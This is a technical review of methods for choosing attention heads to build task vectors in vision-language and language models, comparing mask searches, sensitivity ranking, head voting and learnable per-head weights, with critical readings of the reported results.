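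Searching over coarser units sometimes gave better results, even though the finer searches could have chosen the same sets. Any set of token groups is also a set of individual tokens, yet the token search did worse than the group search on brightening and filling in. It either failed to find the better sets or fitted its ten images too closely. The greedy search had a larger failure of this kind on segmentation, scoring about 0.28 when choosing whole layers and 0.14 when choosing whole heads, although it could have selected a layer by choosing all 16 of its heads. Hojel and colleagues suggest that the search is less likely to get stuck when choosing layers because there are fewer options.

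To see where the useful positions lie, the researchers restricted the segmentation search to one part of the model at a time. The average overlap was 0.125 with encoder positions only, 0.31 with decoder positions only, and 0.325 with both. The decoder positions therefore seem to account for nearly all of the overlap, although the researchers conclude that both parts are essential. The decoder has only a quarter of the layers, but only it has tokens for the blank quadrant, where the answer has to appear.

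### Heads that only work together

The REINFORCE gradient for position i has another form, which shows what the search measures:

∂L/∂θᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) × (average loss with i replaced − average loss with i kept)

*Report on Learning Rules for Discrete-valued Networks* (2023) derives the equivalent result for rewards. The averages are taken over random states of all the other positions, whereas causal mediation tests each head by replacing it alone.

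Suppose the loss is 0 when heads A and B are both replaced and 1 otherwise. Causal mediation would miss such a pair. In the search, B is replaced in 27 per cent of the starting masks, so replacing A lowers the average loss by 0.27. As A becomes more likely to be replaced, replacing B helps more, and the two probabilities rise together. But if five heads worked only as a group, replacing one would help only when the other four were also replaced, which happens in about 0.5 per cent of the starting masks. Noise could easily hide such a rare benefit.

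### Why two searches may choose different heads

Suppose A and B carry the same information, so that replacing either one brings the loss to 0. If chance early draws raise B's probability to 0.95, replacing A helps only in the 5 per cent of masks that leave B out, and A's logit almost stops changing. Another run could just as easily settle on A. Noise can also lead two runs to different local optima, which are sets that no small change improves, and Williams reports that REINFORCE tends to end up in these. Even if two runs end with identical probabilities, the last random draw can include a position in one run and leave it out in the other.

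Work on other methods suggests that such differences are common. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that learns which heads to rescale to counter jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Its runs with three random seeds shared 71 to 79 per cent of their chosen heads, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance, and average performance hardly changed. On GPT-J, the ranking by Adler and colleagues matched the accuracy of causal mediation with largely different heads. The choice of heads still matters, because random sets of ten transferred almost nothing.

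A successful set therefore shows that its heads are enough for the task, but a head outside the set may carry the same information. Repeating the search and counting how often each position appears would help to distinguish indispensable positions from interchangeable ones. Hojel and colleagues report no repeat searches, so their results do not show which positions would appear every time.

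## Multimodal task vectors and later ways of picking heads in vision-language models

MAE-VQGAN has no last token, so Hojel and colleagues had to search for places in the image as well as for heads. Vision-language models avoid this problem because they convert an image into tokens, put these among the words of a question, and write the answer one token at a time. The last token before the answer can therefore draw on everything before it. In 2024, Huang and colleagues adapted the random search to these models. Later methods instead rank heads individually by how strongly they react to examples, how well they classify, or how much they help the model find the right answer.

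### The head search for images and text

For question answering, Huang and colleagues ran 100 prompts with four worked examples each and averaged each head's last-token output across the prompts. They then used another 100 questions with known answers to choose the heads. Qwen-VL has 32 layers of 32 heads, so the search involves 1,024 yes-or-no choices, one per head. It works like the search on images, but processes one question at a time and samples 32 random masks for each. The loss is −log P(y₁), where y₁ is the first token of the right answer. As before, a final random draw sets the mask. At inference, the same means replace the outputs of the same heads for every new question.

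The loss covers only the first token of the answer. If the answer is "traffic light", how much a head helps the model predict "light" after "traffic" doesn't affect the search. This doesn't matter for multiple-choice tasks, where the answer is a single letter, but it could matter for longer answers.

The search is also much shorter than the one on images, with 3,200 runs of the model instead of 192,000. Each update uses 32 runs instead of 320 to adjust about the same number of logits, and the published algorithm subtracts no baseline, so the estimate for any single head must be very noisy. The logits also start at random values, so two searches begin from different places. Ma, Gou and colleagues (2025), in *Where and What Matters*, report that repeated searches chose inconsistent heads, some of which had little or no effect on the model's predictions.

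### Accuracy with the learned mask

The table shows accuracy on two sets of questions about images. VizWiz contains photos that blind people took and the questions they asked about them. OK-VQA contains questions that require outside knowledge. The task-vector columns give accuracy with no examples in the prompt.

| Model | VizWiz: no examples | VizWiz: 8 examples | VizWiz: task vector | OK-VQA: no examples | OK-VQA: 8 examples | OK-VQA: task vector |
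|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 7B | 35.2% | 44.3% | 45.6% | 58.6% | 61.5% | 62.0% |
| Idefics2 8B | 31.3% | 43.8% | 52.5% | 52.4% | 52.3% | 53.0% |
| VILA-1.5 8B | 28.0% | 44.2% | 55.2% | 32.8% | 36.5% | 40.6% |
| MANTIS 8B | 36.3% | 27.5% | 51.0% | 51.7% | 52.0% | 52.8% |

The gains are large on VizWiz and mostly small on OK-VQA, possibly because some VizWiz questions can't be answered from the photo and the model should respond "unanswerable". A search that scores the first token could find heads that make the model give this response more often, either when it is correct or in general. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether the gains come from this or from better reading of the images.

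Huang and colleagues also tested the method on flowers and birds. Each prompt showed one labelled image of each of two species, and the model had to say which of the two a third image showed. They used 30 per cent of the species to compute the means and choose the heads, and tested on the rest. Qwen-VL rose from 55.0 to 78.1 per cent on flowers and from 56.5 to 80.0 per cent on birds. The other three models started between 82.8 and 88.7 per cent and gained between 1 and 6 points. Qwen-VL's starting scores were close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it had barely been using the labelled images, and the task vector seems to have fixed a problem that the other models didn't have.

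On Qwen-VL, the researchers also compared the method with function vectors and with the original visual task vectors:

| Method | VizWiz | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 35.2% | 58.6% |
| Function vector | 36.4% | 59.0% |
| Visual task vector | 37.0% | 58.9% |
| Multimodal task vector | 45.6% | 62.0% |

These differences are weak evidence about the choice of heads. The function vector was inserted at layer 20 without a search for a better layer, a serious handicap given how much Da Silva and colleagues gained from tuning such settings. The visual task vector comes from almost the same search, but with only 10 prompts to compute the means and 10 to choose the heads, and one example per prompt. Its low score suggests the search needs more data or prompts in the right format.

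### How much the choice of heads contributes

Huang and colleagues do not report how many heads the mask keeps or how well a random mask would do. Their transfer experiment on VILA comes closest to isolating the effect of head choice. They took the heads chosen on VizWiz, filled them with means from OK-VQA, and tested on OK-VQA. Accuracy was 38.3 per cent, compared with 40.6 per cent for heads chosen on OK-VQA itself and 32.8 per cent for the unmodified model, so the VizWiz heads kept about 70 per cent of the gain. Heads chosen on flowers worked as well on birds as heads chosen on birds, at 89.9 and 89.7 per cent respectively.

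These results could mean that similar tasks depend on the same heads. They could also mean that many different sets of heads work about equally well, which would fit the inconsistent search results. Testing random masks of the same size would help distinguish the two explanations.

Another experiment suggests that the search matters more than the amount of data in the means. A task vector built for VILA from a single prompt with four examples reached 57.4 per cent on VizWiz, slightly above the vector averaged over 100 prompts, so the averaging probably doesn't explain the improvement over ordinary prompting. An ordinary prompt with four examples reached 39.3 per cent, but the comparison isn't like for like because the search also learns from labelled questions that the ordinary prompt doesn't use.

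The quality of the examples can matter a lot, though. Qwen-VL's accuracy on VizWiz rose from 45.6 to 58.1 per cent when a representative set of examples, picked by an algorithm, replaced a random set. This increase was larger than the original gain over the unmodified model.

### Ranking heads by how much they change

Ma and colleagues first choose the heads without any search, then use REINFORCE to decide which vector to put in each one.

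To choose the heads, they run the model on a query qᵢ alone and on cᵢ, the same query with examples before it. The sensitivity of head j is the average length of the change in its output at the last token:

Δⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖oⱼ(cᵢ) − oⱼ(qᵢ)‖

The K heads with the highest Δⱼ receive the task vector. This score averages the lengths of the changes in a head's output and ignores their directions. If examples change the output by (3, 4) on one query and by (−3, −4) on another, both changes have length 5, so the head's sensitivity is 5. But the average change is zero, so the head's mean output would contain no information about the examples. A high score shows that a head responds to context, but not that it responds in the same way each time or that its response helps. Heads with longer outputs also tend to score higher.

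The second stage may help with heads of this kind. For each chosen head, the researchers collect its outputs on many few-shot prompts and group them into M clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts nearby points together. The centres of the clusters, vⱼ₁ to vⱼₘ, are the candidate vectors. Each candidate has a logit θⱼₘ and a probability

pⱼₘ = exp(θⱼₘ) / Σₖ exp(θⱼₖ)

where the sum runs over all the candidates for that head. The method draws one candidate per head, replaces the heads' outputs with them, and measures the reward r, which is the negative of the loss. It then compares the reward with a running average r̄ and divides by a running standard deviation σ:

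A = (r − r̄) / (σ + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. REINFORCE changes each logit in proportion to A(1 − pⱼₘ) if the method drew that candidate, and to −Apⱼₘ if it didn't. Suppose a head has four equally likely candidates, and a draw earns a reward two standard deviations above the average. With a step size of 1, the logit of the chosen candidate rises by 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 and the other three fall by 0.5 each. The running average is the baseline that the earlier searches lacked. At the end, the method keeps the most probable candidate for each head instead of making a final random draw.

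Ma and colleagues' method, like averaging, gives every test question the same vector in a given head, though they argue that a single mean loses details of the task. Its advantage is that it can choose that vector by how well it works, whereas averaging weights every prompt equally.

They compared the methods on the same four kinds of data and a set of textures. The last column is the plain average of the five scores, which differs slightly from some of the published averages.

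| Model and method | VizWiz | OK-VQA | Textures | Flowers | Birds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL, 4 examples | 42.0% | 54.6% | 55.5% | 54.7% | 56.2% | 52.6% |
| Qwen-VL, function vector | 40.5% | 52.8% | 53.2% | 53.0% | 53.6% | 50.6% |
| Qwen-VL, multimodal task vector | 45.6% | 60.5% | 76.5% | 78.1% | 80.0% | 68.1% |
| Qwen-VL, sensitivity-aware | 58.3% | 61.9% | 80.5% | 81.5% | 82.3% | 72.9% |
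| Idefics2, 4 examples | 40.8% | 51.5% | 89.1% | 84.3% | 87.3% | 70.6% |
| Idefics2, function vector | 26.8% | 44.5% | 56.5% | 54.4% | 67.7% | 50.0% |
| Idefics2, multimodal task vector | 52.5% | 53.0% | 89.1% | 83.8% | 89.8% | 73.6% |
| Idefics2, sensitivity-aware | 60.6% | 54.1% | 92.5% | 86.7% | 90.2% | 76.8% |

The new method scores higher on every dataset, but VizWiz accounts for much of the difference in the averages. Its lead on VizWiz shrinks from 12.7 points to 3.8 when both methods use a representative set of examples instead of a random one. On OK-VQA with Qwen-VL, its 61.9 per cent is no better than the 62.0 per cent in the original results for multimodal task vectors. In *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning*, Ngong, Reza and Near (2026) reuse the 2024 mask search and add noise to the means to protect individual examples. Without the noise, their method reached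 54.6 per cent on VizWiz with Qwen-VL.

Even the baseline scores vary between papers. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) reports 45.5 per cent on VizWiz for the chat release of Qwen-VL with no examples and no intervention. The original multimodal task vector reached almost the same score from a baseline of 35.2 per cent, although on a different selection of questions. We therefore can't use small differences in accuracy between papers to judge which method picks better heads.

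### What the sensitivity ablations show

Ma and colleagues replaced the outputs of the most sensitive heads. On VizWiz with Qwen-VL, accuracy rose from 35.2 to 49.2 per cent as they replaced more heads, then fell sharply beyond about 300. With 300 heads, accuracy also rose with the number of clusters per head and levelled off at around 32. The choice of vectors added 9.1 points in total.

The 49.2 per cent result seems to involve no search over vectors, yet it beats the learned mask's 45.6 per cent, so on this dataset a simple ranking chose heads at least as well as 3,200 runs of trial and reward. The ranking also found the heads in 88 seconds instead of 6,000, though the method still has to search over the clusters afterwards.

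It isn't clear how many heads the method needs. The main experiments are described as using 64 heads with 16 clusters each. But the two gains in the ablation add up to exactly the main result of 58.3 per cent, and the second gain comes from using 300 heads, about 29 per cent of all the heads in Qwen-VL, so the main result may also have used 300. The ablation varies only the number of top-ranked heads, and doesn't test 300 random heads or 300 of the least sensitive ones.

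The comparison with random heads matters because a similar ranking failed in MAE-VQGAN, where replacing the outputs that varied most with the task did more harm than replacing random ones. Sensitivity could work better because it measures the difference between a query with examples and one without, which a task vector is meant to reproduce.

The ranking appears stable across sample sizes, since the same heads stood out with 100 samples and with 500. They differed between Qwen-VL and Idefics2, and between VizWiz and OK-VQA. The difference between datasets seems to conflict with the successful transfer of heads from VizWiz to OK-VQA in VILA, but the two results are compatible if heads other than those that change most on a task can also represent it.

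### Letting a few heads vote

In *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features*, Mitra, Huang and colleagues (2024) treat each head as a small classifier and read the answer directly from the best ones, without putting anything back into the model. Their method, sparse attention vectors, needs about 20 labelled examples per label.

For every head j and label c, they average the head's last-token outputs over the examples with that label. This gives a centroid μⱼ(c). To classify an input x, the head picks the label whose centroid points in the most similar direction:

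ŷⱼ(x) = the label c with the highest cosine similarity between oⱼ(x) and μⱼ(c)

Each head's score is the number of labelled examples it classifies correctly. The 20 highest-scoring heads each predict a label for a new input, and the most common label is the answer. If 12 heads predict "safe" and 8 predict "unsafe", the answer is "safe".

The scoring makes heads look better than they are because each example helps to form one of the centroids it is compared with. Scoring each example against centroids computed without it would be fairer. With 40 examples, there are only 41 possible scores for several hundred heads, so many heads must tie.

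The results are still strong, as the table shows for LLaVA-OneVision 7B on five tasks. The fine-tuning row uses the same number of examples to train with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights.

| Method | Spotting false claims about images | Spotting unsafe content | NaturalBench, all four answers right | Satellite images | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 34.7% | 31.4% | 27.0% | 66.5% | 85.3% |
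| Multimodal task vector | 37.3% | 32.9% | 30.7% | 65.5% | 85.6% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 78.3% | 90.0% | 32.4% | 85.0% | 91.8% |
| Vote of 20 heads | 80.8% | 94.3% | 35.1% | 86.7% | 97.5% |

The first two tasks have two labels each, so random guessing would score about 50 per cent. The unmodified model scores lower, yet some of its heads separate the labels well. It evidently computes much of what it needs but fails to turn it into the right word. A task vector still relies on the model to produce the answer, while a vote skips that step. This could explain most of the gap between the two methods, regardless of the quality of the heads. *Unlocking Few-Shot Capabilities in LVLMs via Prompt Conditioning and Head Selection* (2026) supports this explanation by showing that a small set of last-token heads classifies images better than the model's summary token.

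Voting helps less when the meaning of a label changes from one question to the next. BLINK is a set of visual puzzles with answers such as A, B, C and D, so a centroid for "A" averages over unrelated answers. Overall accuracy rose only from 45.0 to 51.8 per cent, and it fell on counting and on combining several views of a scene.

Mitra and colleagues ran ablations on the first, third and fourth tasks in the table. Twenty heads were nearly as accurate as larger sets. Using two whole layers instead of 20 heads lowered accuracy on all three tasks, most of all on NaturalBench, where it fell from 35.1 to 28.4 per cent. Taking the outputs at the middle token instead of the last reduced accuracy to 2.4 per cent on NaturalBench, but only to 82.7 per cent on satellite images. The method tolerated 5 wrong labels out of every 20, but with 10 wrong, its accuracy at spotting false claims fell to chance.

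The chosen heads don't transfer well between tasks. Heads selected for spotting unsafe content scored 55.3 per cent at spotting false claims, which is only slightly better than guessing, while heads selected on that task scored 80.8 per cent. Mitra and colleagues count the 55.3 per cent as generalization because the unmodified model scores 34.7 per cent.

They also tried giving the heads unequal weights, by reducing a head's weight each time it made a mistake. Accuracy at spotting false claims fell from 82.0 to 73.2 per cent. The algorithm used the weights to pick one head at random and followed that head alone, so the loss may come from giving up the vote and isn't good evidence against weighting. *CALM* (2026), which extends the method to models that process audio, argues for weighting by class, because an equal vote assumes that every selected head is equally reliable for every label.

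### Causal mediation for visual relations

In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) apply the function-vector procedure to relations such as "above" and "left of". Each example contains an image and the names of two objects in it, the second of which stands in the chosen relation to the first. After four examples, the model receives a new image and the name of one object, and has to infer both the relation and the second object.

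The researchers corrupt a prompt by replacing its answers with other objects in the same images. The prompt keeps its format, but its four examples now show four different relations and no longer share one rule. The researchers then compute each head's average indirect effect as Todd and colleagues did.

Unlike Todd and colleagues, they rank the heads separately for each relation, which avoids missing a head that matters greatly for one task but has a low average over all of them. They keep the top ten heads for each relation, most of them in the middle layers, and add the sum of their means at a single layer. Accuracy peaked with 6 to 12 heads, then declined as they added more, up to 50. In Da Silva and colleagues' tests on language models, however, one model kept improving up to 512 heads.

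The vectors had modest effects. In a test with new objects, Qwen3-VL 4B got 21.3 per cent right with four examples in the prompt and 23.3 per cent with the function vector. OpenFlamingo 4B got 9.4 and 11 per cent. Each test image contains six objects, so picking one of the other five at random would give 20 per cent. The models' mean head outputs therefore come from prompts on which they mostly fail, whereas Todd and colleagues used only prompts that the model answered correctly.

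OpenFlamingo's vectors for the four relations are also nearly identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.90. They must consist mostly of something the relations share, perhaps the instruction to name an object. In Qwen3-VL, the similarities range from −0.02 to 0.56, so its vectors are much more specific to each relation.

Fu and colleagues then trained the vectors directly on 1,000 questions, leaving the model unchanged. Accuracy on the new objects rose to 72.2 per cent in Qwen3-VL but only to 13.6 per cent in OpenFlamingo. The Qwen3-VL result shows that a single vector at one layer can make the model use relations it otherwise handles badly. It is weaker evidence about the ten heads, because they supply only the starting point for training. A vector trained from a random start might do equally well, and the main comparison doesn't include one.

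The researchers also combined the vectors to handle diagonal relations such as "above left". They showed the model one example, injected each relation's vector in turn, and measured the probability the model gave to the right answer. These probabilities, scaled to sum to one, became the weights. If "above" gives the answer a probability of 0.3, "left of" gives 0.1 and the others give zero, the combined vector is 0.75 times the first plus 0.25 times the second. On new images, Qwen3-VL got 45.1 per cent right with the combined vector and 28.7 per cent with four examples in the prompt. Each weight applies to a relation's whole vector, and the heads within that vector still count equally.

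### What each rule measures

The four rules give a head credit for different things:

| Method | What earns a head its place | Use of the heads | Heads kept | Model runs to choose them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Replacing it, along with random sets of others, lowers the loss on the first answer token | Replace with means | Set by the search | 3,200 |
| Ma and colleagues | Its output changes a lot when examples precede the query | Replace with chosen cluster centres | 64 or about 300 | About 200 |
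| Mitra and colleagues | Its output alone identifies the right label | Vote | 20 | One per labelled example |
| Fu and colleagues | Patching in its mean raises the probability of the right answer | Add the sum at one layer | 10 per relation | One per head and corrupted prompt |

Only the mask search and causal mediation test whether changing a head changes the answer. The other two rules observe the heads without intervening. A head could separate "safe" from "unsafe" perfectly even if later layers don't use its output. It would then be excellent for voting but useless as an injection site. Conversely, a head might make the model compare two objects without containing any information about which answer is right. That head would matter for a function vector but be useless for voting.

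The numbers of heads aren't directly comparable either. Each voting head has to produce an answer alone, and 20 reasonably accurate heads are enough to outvote a few mistakes. With replacement, every head outside the set still behaves as if the prompt had no examples. The method may need to replace many heads to overcome this, but replacing too many may overwrite information about the question itself.

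A ranking can always produce a small set of top heads, even when many other heads also carry information about the task. *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) applies the same kind of vote to a model that controls robots. The best 20 heads were right 86.75 per cent of the time, but a vote of all 144 heads was right 83.5 per cent of the time, so most heads in that model must carry some information about the task.

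## Learnable task vectors: a fitted weight for every head

If most heads carry some information about a task, there may be no good reason to leave any out. Saglam and colleagues keep every head and fit a weight to each by gradient descent, without changing the model's own parameters. They call the result a learnable task vector. GPT-J has 448 heads, so it needs 448 weights per task.

### One weighted sum per layer

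Let tℓⱼ be the mean output of head j in layer ℓ, Wℓⱼ its output projection and wℓⱼ its weight. The vector for layer ℓ is

vℓ = Σⱼ wℓⱼWℓⱼtℓⱼ

and the model adds vℓ to the residual stream at that layer. GPT-J therefore receives 28 vectors, each a blend of 16 heads, although the abstract describes a single task vector. The weights have no upper or lower limit. A weight of zero drops a head, and a negative weight subtracts its mean. Setting the weights to one for Todd and colleagues' ten heads and to zero for the other 438 would give the ingredients of the function vector, but each mean would enter at its own layer instead of at layer 9.

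### Hiding the task during training

Training needs prompts on which the model does badly, since otherwise a vector would have little to improve. For text, Saglam and colleagues shuffle the answers in the examples, as in causal mediation. At each step, GPT-J first processes 100 prompts with five correct examples each, which supply fresh mean outputs. It then processes 32 shuffled prompts with the vectors added. The loss is

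L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | p̃ᵢ, v)

where p̃ᵢ is a shuffled prompt, yᵢ is the right answer and N is the number of prompts.

Shuffling the labels hides some tasks better than others. With five shuffled examples and no vector, GPT-J still named the right sport for 85.5 per cent of athletes, probably because a list of sports shows what kind of answer to give. Sentiment analysis has only two labels, so if three reviews are positive and two are negative, a random shuffle leaves an average of 2.6 of the five labels correct.

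Another test used regression prompts, which contain no words. Each input x is followed by f(x), the value of an unknown function, and the model has to predict the value for a new input. In the simplest case f(x) = a · x, where x and a each have 20 coordinates, so the model has to work out a from the examples. A small GPT-2 with 12 layers of 8 heads learned to do this from scratch.

Saglam and colleagues argue that shuffling is a poor way to hide a function. A model trained only on linear data expects a linear relationship, and pairs that fit no such relationship would confuse it instead of merely withholding the coefficients. They used long prompts instead. GPT-2 has a learned vector for each position in the sequence, and this model's training prompts had at most 41 examples, so the vectors for later positions never received any training. In the workshop version of the paper, Saglam and colleagues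 report that existing methods degrade significantly even slightly beyond the trained length. The loss is the mean squared error:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ (M(pᵢ; vᶠ) − fᵢ(xᵢ))²

Here M is the model's prediction on the long prompt pᵢ, xᵢ is the new input, and vᶠ is the set of vectors for the function fᵢ. Each function has its own vectors, but all the functions in a class share the same 96 weights, so a function's coefficients must come from the head outputs rather than the weights.

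A long prompt still contains all the correct examples, but the model has trouble using them. A vector could lower the loss by supplying the function or by repairing whatever the untrained positions disrupt. Injecting the vectors for one function into a prompt for another could distinguish these explanations. If the vectors carry their function, the predictions should move towards it.

### The gradient for a single head

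Let gℓ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream at the point where vℓ enters. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂wℓⱼ = gℓ · (Wℓⱼtℓⱼ)

Gradient descent raises a head's weight if the head's projected mean points in a direction that lowers the loss. Suppose two heads in one layer have projected means of (2, 0) and (0, 1), and g = (−0.3, 0.2). The derivatives of the loss with respect to their weights are −0.6 and 0.2, so plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 raises the first weight by 0.3 and lowers the second by 0.1.

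One backward pass gives gℓ for every layer, and so the derivatives for all 448 weights, without the noise that comes from sampling masks. Each weight's gradient also depends on the current weights of the other heads, so if two heads help only as a pair, each still gets a useful gradient as long as the other's weight isn't zero. Saglam and colleagues draw every starting weight from a standard normal distribution, so no pair begins with both weights at zero.

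Training can still take a lot of time and resources, as Saglam and colleagues acknowledge. The regression tasks took about 2,000 steps, but the text tasks took about 120,000 each. At 132 prompts per step, one text task used nearly 16 million prompts. That is roughly 80 times as many as causal mediation needs to rank GPT-J's heads on all 18 of its tasks.

### Regression with 96 weights

Saglam and colleagues trained a version of the small GPT-2, which has 9.5 million parameters, for each of three kinds of function: linear functions, linear functions with only three non-zero coefficients, and small neural networks with one hidden layer. Training prompts had up to 41 examples for the two linear kinds and up to 101 for the neural networks. Test prompts had up to 101 examples for the linear kinds and up to 201 for the neural networks.

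For a fairer comparison, the researchers adapted function vectors by raising the number of heads from 10 to 35, spreading the vector over three layers, and inserting dummy pairs of zeros at five places in the prompt. The function vector still helped only somewhat on linear functions. The learnable task vector kept the error close to the unmodified model's best, even at the longest prompts. Training on 56 examples for linear functions and 126 for networks was enough, so it didn't need training at those lengths.

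This transfer to longer prompts is evidence against a narrow repair, because a correction fitted to the position vectors at 56 examples shouldn't work at 101 examples, where the position vectors are different. But all the untrained position vectors lack whatever training would have given them, so one correction might work for all of them.

The weights also worked on data unlike their training data. When the researchers added random noise to the function values, the function vector performed considerably worse, while the learnable task vector needed training prompts of 71 examples to match its performance with 56 on clean data. With unevenly spread inputs, the learnable task vector's error fluctuated more but stayed low on average.

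Saglam and colleagues compared their method with LoRA to check whether it was just a form of fine-tuning. Their version of LoRA added a pair of thin matrices, with 4,096 parameters per pair, to each of the four attention matrices in every layer, for a total of 196,608 trainable parameters. LoRA brought no notable improvement, even when trained on the longest prompts. They attribute this to LoRA's reliance on the model's existing position vectors, which are untrained at these lengths. They conclude that their own 96 weights work by encoding the task.

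The LoRA result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Training only 96 weights could still be fine-tuning, because gradient descent fits them to the right answers just as it fits LoRA's matrices. LoRA also could have failed because of its settings, since it had the same 2,000 steps to train about 2,000 times as many parameters.

### What happens to the final hidden state

To see how the vectors work, Saglam and colleagues examined the last hidden state (the residual stream after the final layer). They ran 25,600 prompts through the unmodified model at its trained length, where it performs best, and through each modified model at the maximum length. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the unmodified model's states and each modified model's states, which is zero when the two distributions are identical.

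| Model at the maximum length | Linear | Sparse linear | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1.098 | 1.110 | 0.103 |
| Function vector | 0.646 | 0.572 | 0.223 |
| Learnable vector, training prompts at the model's trained length | 1.000 | 1.056 | 0.095 |
| Learnable vector, training prompts somewhat longer (56, 56 and 126 examples) | 0.532 | 0.260 | 0.016 |
| Learnable vector, training prompts at the maximum length | 0.300 | 0.096 | 0.038 |

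Saglam and colleagues infer that the vector works mainly by dominating the last hidden state and aligning it with that of the well-performing model. In the third row, which serves as a control, weights trained where the model already does well barely change the divergence.

However, the divergence doesn't track performance closely. Training on prompts longer than 56 examples didn't significantly improve the predictions, yet it cut the divergence from 0.532 to 0.300 on linear functions and from 0.260 to 0.096 on sparse ones.

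The measure also ignores much of the hidden state. For each model, the researchers found the single direction along which its states varied most, then compared the two distributions along those directions after rescaling. Because the directions can differ and the states are rescaled, rotating or doubling all of one model's states would leave the divergence unchanged. The comparison does not match states prompt by prompt, so a model could produce the right overall spread of states while assigning many of them to the wrong functions.

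### Thirty comparisons on GPT-J

Saglam and colleagues used 15 text tasks, each with zero-shot prompts and with prompts of five shuffled examples. They counted every query, including those that GPT-J can't answer even when given correct examples, so the accuracies are lower than in the original function-vector results. The last row is the plain average over all 15 tasks.

| Task | Zero-shot: no vector | Function vector | Learnable vector | Shuffled: no vector | Function vector | Learnable vector |
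|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 2.3% | 35.2% | 53.5% | 37.5% | 64.5% | 65.6% |
| English to French | 0.0% | 23.4% | 53.5% | 52.0% | 71.9% | 75.4% |
| Sentiment | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.9% | 74.6% | 69.5% | 94.5% |
| Finding a place name in a sentence | 6.6% | 37.9% | 27.3% | 23.4% | 43.4% | 57.4% |
| Average of 15 tasks | 3.2% | 24.5% | 41.2% | 42.5% | 53.3% | 65.6% |

The learnable vector had the highest accuracy in 29 of the 30 comparisons, which also included three other kinds of task vector. The exception was finding place names without examples, where the function vector did better.

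Saglam and colleagues count 19 of the 30 as statistically significant wins. Each accuracy comes from 256 prompts and has a margin of error of up to about 6 points. They call a win significant if the learnable vector's score lies above the 95 per cent intervals of all its rivals, without accounting for the uncertainty in that score. For antonyms without examples, the learnable vector scored 53.5 ± 6.2 per cent and the best rival scored 46.4 ± 5.6, which they count as a significant win even though the intervals overlap widely. Under a standard test that accounts for both margins, 14 wins are significant. The method is still clearly the most accurate of the group, but its margin is uncertain in about half the comparisons.

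The sentiment row shows a limit of training on shuffled prompts. The learnable vector reached 94.5 per cent with five shuffled reviews in the prompt, far above every other method, but only 10.9 per cent without them. As with causal mediation, shuffled prompts give little credit for conveying the format of the answer, because they already show it, while a zero-shot prompt doesn't.

The comparison also heavily favors the learnable vector over the function vector. The learnable vector trains on 10,000 samples for each task, and it trains on one of the two test formats. These advantages can't fully explain its lead, because its average lead is larger on zero-shot prompts (16.7 points) than on shuffled ones (12.3 points).

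### The random start in the fitted weights

Saglam and colleagues plotted the heads' fitted weights as heat maps and found no meaningful pattern that would show where a task resides. The weights lay between −3 and 3 on all the tasks. The researchers suggest that any structure may be too subtle to see.

A simpler explanation for the regression heat maps may be that they mostly show the weights' random starting values. The weights start as standard normal draws, and the chance that all 96 lie between −3 and 3 before any training is about 77 per cent. The preprint's appendix gives a learning rate of 0.00005 for all experiments. The optimizer, Adam, usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so 2,000 steps would move it by roughly 0.1 at most, compared with a standard deviation of 1 for the starting values. If those settings are right, the final weights would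 have a correlation of about 0.99 with their starting values.

Such small changes could still improve the predictions, because training pushes all 96 weights in useful directions at once, while the random starting values have no consistent direction. The hidden-state divergence on linear functions falls steadily as the training prompts get longer, which suggests that training had an effect. The regression runs may also have used a higher learning rate, since the main text mentions a lower rate for text than for regression, which conflicts with a single rate for everything. Plotting the change in each weight, instead of its final value, would show how far training moved the weights on the regression tasks.

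The same argument doesn't apply to text, where 120,000 steps of up to 0.00005 each could move a weight by 6, enough to erase its starting value. But the starting value may still persist after a long run, because gradient descent changes only what affects the loss.

Suppose two heads in a layer have identical projected means, and the loss is lowest when their weights add up to 1. The weights start at 1.8 and −1.2, which add up to 0.6. Both receive the same gradient at every step, so they rise together and stop at 2.0 and −1.0. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would work equally well. A reader of the heat map would conclude that the second head opposes the task, but the two heads do the same thing and their weights differ only because of their random initial values. Exact duplicates are unlikely in a real model, but the problem also arises when heads differ only in ways that don't affect later layers.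 A head with no effect on the answer gets no gradient and keeps its initial weight, which could be large.

A small weight can also be misleading. If a head's output on a shuffled prompt is already close to its mean, adding more of the mean may not help, even if the model couldn't do the task without that head.

### Whether the model itself uses such weights

Saglam and colleagues take their accuracy results as support for their hypothesis that transformers represent in-context tasks as a weighted sum of head outputs. In an ordinary run, though, each layer adds its projected head outputs without further weights, so there are no existing head weights for training to recover. The fitted weights describe how much of each head's mean output a researcher should add to get a good answer, given what the heads are already producing.

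A weaker version of the hypothesis is that the heads with large weights are the ones the model relies on when the prompt contains real examples. Researchers could test this by ablating those heads on correct few-shot prompts, as Yin and Steinhardt did with function-vector heads, and by repeating the training from several random starts.

The accuracy gains don't show that the fitted weights are responsible, either, because the learnable vector also differs from the function vector in using all the heads and injecting the result at every layer. Saglam and colleagues cite injection at every layer to explain why another method, in-context vectors, did well. That method adds a separate vector at each layer, taken from the main direction in which the layer's activations change, and fits no weights for the heads. It averaged 31.1 per cent on the zero-shot prompts, compared with 24.5 per cent for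 function vectors. Pham and colleagues also found that distributed injection improves accuracy. Giving each of the ten function-vector heads a weight of one and adding each head's mean at that head's layer would show how much of the gain remains for the fitted weights to explain.

Gradient descent can also fit a task vector directly, without building it from head outputs or anything else the model computes on the examples. Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, train a vector this way and add it to the hidden states at one layer. Their vectors, which they also call learned task vectors, outperform vectors extracted from the model's activations.

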